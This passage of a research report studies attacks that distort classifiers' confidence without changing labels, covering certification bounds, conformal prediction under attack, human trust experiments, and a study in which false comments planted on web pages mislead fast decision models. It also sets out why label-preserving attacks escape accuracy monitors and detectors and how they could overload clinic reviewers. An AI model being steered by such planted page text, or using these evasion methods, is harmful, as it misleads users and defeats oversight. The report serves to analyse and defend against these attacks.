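$$\text{Brier}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Big]$$

Suppose the system labels one image correctly with confidence 0.9 and another wrongly with confidence 0.6. If an attacker lowers the first confidence to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.8, the average squared error rises from 0.185 to 0.365 (own calculation).

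ECE is harder, because gaps of opposite sign cancel inside a bin and a small change can move a prediction into another bin. The researchers search numerically for the worst combination of confidences and bins. Their search beat two simpler methods, but it may miss the true maximum, so they call the result approximate. The inequality behind the theoretical maximum for ECE, which ignores cancellation, gives a strict but looser bound (own derivation):

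$$\text{ECE} \le \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n) + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n\Big]$$

The next table shows the lowest approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 among models whose certified accuracy was close to the highest the researchers achieved. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose label is correct and provably can't change. The second column gives the budget when spread evenly over the image (own calculation).

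| L2 budget | Brightness steps per pixel value | Certified accuracy | Lowest worst-case ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 83–86% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 74–78% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 47.1% |

The guarantee is useful only for perturbations so small that rounding would mostly erase them when the image is saved in an ordinary file. At a budget of about one brightness step, ECE could still reach 27%, and at larger budgets the guarantee rules out very little. The guarantee also covers only predictions whose labels the system can certify. These figures come from the best models after extra training, including training on calibration attacks.

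Certification also takes a lot of computation, as the main experiments used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Stronger noise gave better bounds at large perturbation budgets but worse ones at small budgets.

Smoothing can also change the predictions themselves. Obadinma and colleagues applied it to 100 CIFAR-100 images and found that the lower limits on confidence were similar for original and attacked images, though with wide error bars. Average certified accuracy was 74% for the original images but 59% after an underconfidence attack, even though the attack had preserved the original network's labels.

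### Certificates for medical images

Fillioux and colleagues designed CalCErt to avoid smoothing and retraining. It works on any trained classifier whose gradients one can compute. Instead of the overall ECE, it bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin $k$:

$$\text{error under attack} \;\le\; \text{error on clean data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}} + L_k R$$

The second term allows for chance when a bin contains only $m_k$ examples, with $\alpha = 0.05$. This term is 0.14 for 100 examples and 0.30 for 20 (own calculation). In the last term, $R$ is the L2 budget and $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which confidence changes with the input for any example in the bin. The bound applies only to examples far enough from the bin's edges that the attack can't move them into another bin.

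The researchers tested the method on 11 medical image tasks with a budget of 0.1. Spread evenly over a 28-by-28-pixel image, that budget changes each pixel by less than one brightness step (own calculation). On the eight tasks with similar training and test data, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for the two smaller vision transformers. Using the error measured on noisy or attacked validation images as the bound held in only 34% to 48% of bins.

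CalCErt's certificate fails in up to 10% of bins, so it is more like a cautious estimate than a guarantee. One reason for the failures is that CalCErt estimates $L_k$ from the gradient at the original image, and confidence may change faster nearby. Another is that the second term accounts for random sampling but not for attacks that lower accuracy by changing predicted labels. Label-preserving attacks do not change accuracy, so the argument is sounder for them than for the standard attacks in the experiments (own observation).

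The bounds also give doctors little information. On those eight tasks, they differed from the true calibration error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for the two smaller transformers. If a bin's true error were 0.05, a typical bound might be about 0.4. On three tasks whose training and test scans differed, the bounds held less often, in as few as 23% of bins for a ResNet-18. Fillioux and colleagues describe the method as an exploratory first step and say the bounds can become vacuous when confidence is very sensitive to the input.

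### Prediction sets under attack

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often that set contains the correct one, even if the network's confidence is badly calibrated. An attacker who alters new inputs breaks this guarantee, because the inputs no longer match the calibration data.

Suppose a clinic's system outputs the set of labels with a probability of at least 0.30. For one melanoma, it gives "mole" 0.55 and "melanoma" 0.40, so the set includes both labels and a doctor reviews the case. If an attacker raises "mole" to 0.90, "melanoma" drops out of the set. An underconfidence attack can instead add a label. If it lowers "mole" from 0.95 to 0.40 for a harmless mole and raises "melanoma" to 0.31, "melanoma" enters the set and the clinic gets a needless referral (own example).

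Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied attacking the calibration images too as a remedy. The correct labels then fit those images worse, so the system has to accept more labels to reach its 90% coverage target. Coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack. If the attack on new inputs has the same form and strength, the calibration images and new inputs match again and the usual guarantee holds again.

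A defender rarely knows the attacker's strength, so Qian and Xing ask when coverage would stay close to the target, for example between 87% and 93%. For small perturbations, they find that it does so over a range of attack strengths with a width of

$$\frac{\beta}{\|\nabla f\| \cdot g(Q)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the tolerance (0.03 in the example), $\|\nabla f\|$ is how fast the network's probabilities change with the input, and $g(Q)$ measures how many scores lie near the threshold. A stronger calibration attack moves this range towards stronger test attacks but doesn't widen it, so a system calibrated on strong attacks may produce needlessly large prediction sets for clean images.

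The experiments used a single-step attack for both calibration and testing. An attacker with the same budget could take many steps and do more damage than the calibration accounted for (own inference). Other versions of conformal prediction guarantee coverage against any perturbation within an L2 limit. Qian and Xing describe one that combines randomised smoothing with a modified threshold, and two later methods that keep the guarantee with much smaller prediction sets.

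None of these coverage guarantees limits the size of the set. A set that lists every label always contains the correct one, so an underconfidence attack can make the output useless while coverage stays above 90%.

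## Studies of people and systems that rely on confidence

People accept more wrong answers when a system displays too much confidence and reject more correct ones when it displays too little. In the experiments behind this finding, researchers chose the displayed confidence themselves instead of attacking a classifier. The claim that altering an image could lead a person to make these mistakes is therefore an inference from separate experiments.

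### What each attack does to 10,000 cases

Suppose a clinic's three-class system labels 10,000 skin photographs and gets 9,500 right. The clinic accepts every label with a confidence of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to doctors, who correct any mistakes. Without an attack, it accepts 8,550 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, and the doctors receive 950 correct labels and 400 wrong ones.

Now suppose an attacker can alter every photograph. Lowering confidence pushes 90% of the accepted cases below the cutoff. Raising confidence is harder and lifts only 50% of the referred cases above it. The random attack always reaches its target confidence, which it draws uniformly between 1/3 and 1. The figures in this example are invented.

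| Attack | Wrong labels accepted | Correct labels sent to doctors | All cases sent to doctors | Error rate among accepted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 950 | 1,350 | 1.2% |
| Underconfidence | 10 | 8,645 | 9,135 | 1.2% |
| Overconfidence | 300 | 475 | 675 | 3.2% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 300 | 8,645 | 8,845 | 26.0% |
| Random confidence | 75 | 8,075 | 8,500 | 5.0% |

The system's accuracy is 95% in every row. The overconfidence attack triples the number of mistakes the clinic accepts, but it halves the doctors' workload, so the staff might welcome the change. Under the random attack, accepted labels are wrong as often as labels overall, so the cutoff no longer helps separate correct labels from wrong ones.

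Under the underconfidence attack, the clinic accepts only 10 wrong labels, but the doctors get almost seven times as many cases. If they can review only 1,500, chosen at random, and the clinic releases the other labels unchecked, about 420 mistakes go uncorrected, more than the overconfidence attack causes. If the clinic holds the unchecked cases back instead, patients wait longer.

### Do people follow the number?

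Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to use eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker then chose whether to keep their prediction or use a model's. Only some groups saw the model's confidence.

Showing people the model's confidence made them rely on the model significantly more when confidence was above 80%, but made little difference at lower levels. This interaction accounted for about 20% of the variation that other factors left unexplained (own calculation). The pattern held even when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction.

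Final decisions were no more accurate when people saw the model's confidence. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The cases that were hard for the model were usually hard for people too. The clinic example assumes that doctors correct every mistake they see. If the photographs that are hard for the classifier are also hard for doctors, a referral protects the patient less, and an attack that prevents the referral does less extra harm.

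Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, had 1,224 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Different groups saw identical predictions, but the confidence shown with them was between 0.5 and 0.8 for some groups and between 0.8 and 1 for others, so the design resembles a label-preserving attack.

Among participants who saw a model that was right 55% of the time, the model's high confidence raised their estimates of its accuracy by 7 percentage points, or 0.72 standard deviations. But across the experiment, high confidence changed how often people switched to the model's prediction by at most 0.15 standard deviations, and every 95% interval for this effect included zero.

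The model's track record mattered more. In the second half of the experiment, Rechkemmer and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been in the first half. Reporting 95% accuracy instead of 55% raised switching by 0.75 standard deviations. A label-preserving attack does not change a model's track record, so people keep their main reason to trust the model.

Obadinma and colleagues measured calibration error but not its effect on decisions. They cite studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Rechkemmer and Yin as evidence that high confidence makes people rely more on a model. Zhang and colleagues' results support this, but the only effect that Rechkemmer and Yin's results clearly support is a change in belief.

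The studies' designs may explain why their results differ. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' income experiment saw both high and low confidence scores, while each participant in Rechkemmer and Yin's dating experiment saw only one range. An attack on a few selected cases resembles the income experiment, because the altered scores stand out against ordinary ones, while an attack that shifts every score is closer to the dating experiment (own inference).

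### A shift of ten points

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to simulating an attack's effect on users. In the study, 126 people tried to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. Participants answered, saw a model's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The model was right 70% of the time in all three groups of participants, but its average confidence differed between groups.

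| Average confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy from the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Shifting the model's confidence by only ten points in either direction removed about two fifths of the benefit participants got from its help. The effects were 0.61 standard deviations for overconfidence and 0.68 for underconfidence (own calculations). Only 11 of the 42 people in the overconfidence group noticed that the model's confidence was too high, and 12 of the 42 in the underconfidence group noticed that it was too low. Successful attacks on image classifiers have moved average confidence by more than 40 points, which could do more harm but might also be easier to notice.

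In a second experiment with another 126 participants, the researchers told each group whether its model was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on practice answers. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated model then recognised the problem. Those with the overconfident model followed fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones, and overall results did not improve. Participants also lost trust in the model's predictions, although these were as accurate as before. Doctors could react the same way if their clinic discovered an attack on its confidence scores and warned them.

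Smaller errors in confidence may matter less. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people rain forecasts and loan predictions from calibrated and uncalibrated networks. Calibration cut the rain model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but it did not change how much people said they trusted the model, and on its own it did not bring their decisions closer to the model's predictions. Each version of the rain forecast had only 30 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

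Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them. They used a formula from prospect theory, a theory of how people judge risks:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the displayed probability, $w(p)$ is how likely it feels, and $\gamma = 0.71$ for Americans. Raising a displayed probability from 0.50 to 0.60 makes it feel about 7 percentage points higher, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 makes it feel about 16 points higher (own calculation). If the formula holds for classifier confidence, an attack that raises already high confidence affects people more than the size of the change suggests.

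### After a few confident mistakes

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people discover that a confident answer was wrong. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score, and bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right. They learned the result immediately. The questions were made up so that nobody could look up the answers.

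One group of 30 participants saw five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth question. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and their judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. After the five mistakes, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the control group earned 5.2. Another group saw five correct answers with low confidence instead and earned 4.2 cents per question.

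The average session lasted less than seven minutes, although Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-term. Part of the damage had faded by the last 20 questions, when people who had seen the confident mistakes judged 90% of answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%. But they bet 5.3 cents on average, compared with the control group's 6.8. They had mostly relearned how to read the confidence scores but were still less willing to act on them. When only the maths questions or only the trivia questions included confident mistakes, people bet less on both kinds.

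ECE was about the same in every group, so it would not have revealed the cause. The paper gives it as roughly 0.3%, which must mean 0.3. Even on the questions the researchers call calibrated, the system was right 70% of the time with an average confidence of only 57%, which implies an ECE of about 0.27 (own calculation). The confidence scores on those questions separated right answers from wrong ones well but were far too low.

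This experiment is relevant to attacks that people discover. Participants learned of each mistake within seconds, whereas a doctor who accepts a classifier's confident diagnosis of "mole" may not learn of a mistake for months. Until then, the more likely harm is that the doctor keeps trusting the system.

### Can people learn to correct false confidence?

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether practice helps people use an AI's confidence to judge its answers. They showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle and asked them whether each was correct. The puzzle had no real solution, so confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants received feedback after each of the 50 trials.

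| Confidence pattern | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. The reversed pattern, which resembles maximum miscalibration, was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants never adapted, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

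Li and Steyvers modelled the learning with an equation that converts displayed confidence $c$ into perceived accuracy $v$:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its confidence. In the reversed group, average $w$ fell from 0.59 to −1.2. For someone with the group's average values, an answer with 90% confidence would have seemed 87% likely to be right at the start and 10% likely at the end (own calculation). Those who failed to adapt ended with a $w$ of almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped using the AI's confidence.

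These conditions were good for learning because the pattern was fixed, feedback was immediate, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A real attacker could alter only some inputs or change the attack's direction. People who had learned to distrust high confidence would then misjudge the inputs the attacker left alone.

### Fast decision models on poisoned web pages

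Software often applies a fixed cutoff to confidence and can't sense, as a person might, that something is wrong. Li, Wu and colleagues studied such systems in *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026). They tested four models that choose an action on a web page and give its probability without writing out any reasoning: Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14 from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1.

In each of the 1,440 tasks, the model had to click the right answer to a calculation. The attacker could change only a comment on the page, which either stated a false result or gave a false meaning to a number or symbol. Average ECE rose from 2.6% on clean pages to about 36% with either kind of comment.

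Most of these attacks changed the chosen action, so the rise in ECE is weak evidence about label-preserving attacks. The table covers only the tasks that each model got right on the clean page, and separates cases where the model kept its action from those where it changed it.

| Model and false comment | Kept, probability not lower | Kept, lower probability | Changed, confidence below 0.8 | Changed, confidence 0.8 or more |
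|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13, result | 1% | 37% | 15% | 46% |
| Jev 1.13, meaning | 3% | 34% | 21% | 43% |
| Jev 1.14, result | 13% | 70% | 9% | 8% |
| Jev 1.14, meaning | 3% | 24% | 23% | 50% |
| Luna Decisions, result | 7% | 33% | 23% | 37% |
| Luna Decisions, meaning | 3% | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1, result | 2% | 43% | 8% | 46% |
| Microsoft Decision-1, meaning | 5% | 36% | 19% | 40% |

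When a model kept the correct action, the probability it assigned to that action fell in 81% to 97% of cases (own calculation). Some of these drops don't matter, such as one from 0.99 to 0.98, which would not cross any reasonable cutoff.

The study's totals for Jev 1.13 show that the probability of many correct actions fell below the 0.8 cutoff. On clean pages, the model chose correctly on 1,365 tasks, with a probability below 0.8 on 123 of them. With a false result on the page, it kept the correct action on 527 of the 1,365, but at most 228 of these still had a probability of 0.8 or more, so at least 299 were below it. At most 123 of those could have been below 0.8 on the clean pages, so the false result pushed at least 176 correct actions below the cutoff without changing them. The same reasoning gives at least 261 of 498 for the comments about meaning (own derivations).

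A program with a confidence cutoff of 0.8 would have rejected those correct actions or passed them to a person. The attacker had not tried to cause this, and a comment written only to lower the model's confidence might cause it more often.

The cutoff also failed to stop wrong actions. With a false result on the page, 75% of the Jev 1.13 actions that passed the 0.8 cutoff were wrong, compared with 0.7% on clean pages. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 increased the share of wrong actions to 96%. Nearly all the errors at 0.8 were actions that the comment had changed, so they were ordinary confident mistakes.

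### Forcing slower and costlier processing

Low confidence can also raise computing costs in systems that run without human involvement. In a model cascade, a fast model processes each input first and passes low-confidence cases to a slower model. An early-exit network makes a prediction partway through its layers and stops there if confidence is high enough. An underconfidence attack on either system could force the full computation on every input, even if the final answer stays the same.

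Li, Wu and colleagues report that, on a sample of 48 tasks, Luna Decisions took an average of 0.29 seconds per decision, while a version of the same base model that reasoned briefly first took 1.94 seconds. If a company combined the two in a cascade that normally passed 10% of decisions to the slower version, the average time would be 0.48 seconds. An attacker who pushed confidence below the cutoff on every decision would raise the average to 2.23 seconds, or 4.6 times as long (own calculation). The answers might improve, because the reasoning version was right on 96% of the poisoned inputs, compared with 39% for the fast one.

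This is only an estimate. The research for this report did not include a search for experiments on slowdown attacks or a check of incident databases for attacks on deployed systems. None of the studies cited documents a label-preserving attack outside a laboratory, but this is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a victim may never notice one.

### Why not simply change the label?

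An attacker with one target and a free choice of method will often do better to change the label than to alter only the confidence. For example, someone who wants a clinic to miss a melanoma gains nothing if the classifier still labels it "melanoma" with lower confidence.

Sometimes, though, the label already suits the attacker. A borrower who plans to default, and whom the model labels "will repay" with a confidence of 0.55, needs only to raise that confidence. A cutoff also makes changing labels harder, because the new label must have high confidence too. In a two-class model, turning a correct label with 0.95 confidence into a wrong one with 0.90 requires changing the margin by 5.1, while raising the confidence of an existing mistake from 0.55 to 0.90 requires changing it by 2.0 (own calculation). However, an accurate model makes few mistakes that an attacker could use this way.

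Leaving predictions unchanged does the most to hide an attack when the attack is large. Changing 10 labels out of 10,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which few monitors would notice. In the clinic example, the overconfidence attack made the clinic accept 200 more mistakes. Turning 200 correct labels into confident errors would also add 200 accepted mistakes, but it would lower accuracy from 95% to 93%, which a careful monitor might catch. Detectors were also usually worse at spotting label-preserving attacks than ordinary ones.

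Smaller perturbations help an attacker mainly when the goal is to lower confidence. They make confidence easier to falsify, but an attacker still needs a reason to do so.

An attacker might lower a classifier's confidence without changing its predictions in order to overload the people who review uncertain cases. Someone who wants to delay a hospital's diagnoses or raise a competitor's costs doesn't need any particular answer to be wrong. Changing harmless cases to "melanoma" would also fill the doctors' queue, but it would produce obvious false alarms and lower the measured accuracy. With an underconfidence attack, the doctors find that the labels were right, and the manager may conclude that the classifier is merely cautious and lower the confidence cutoff for review. If the attack then stops, the hospital will accept mistakes that the old cutoff would have caught.
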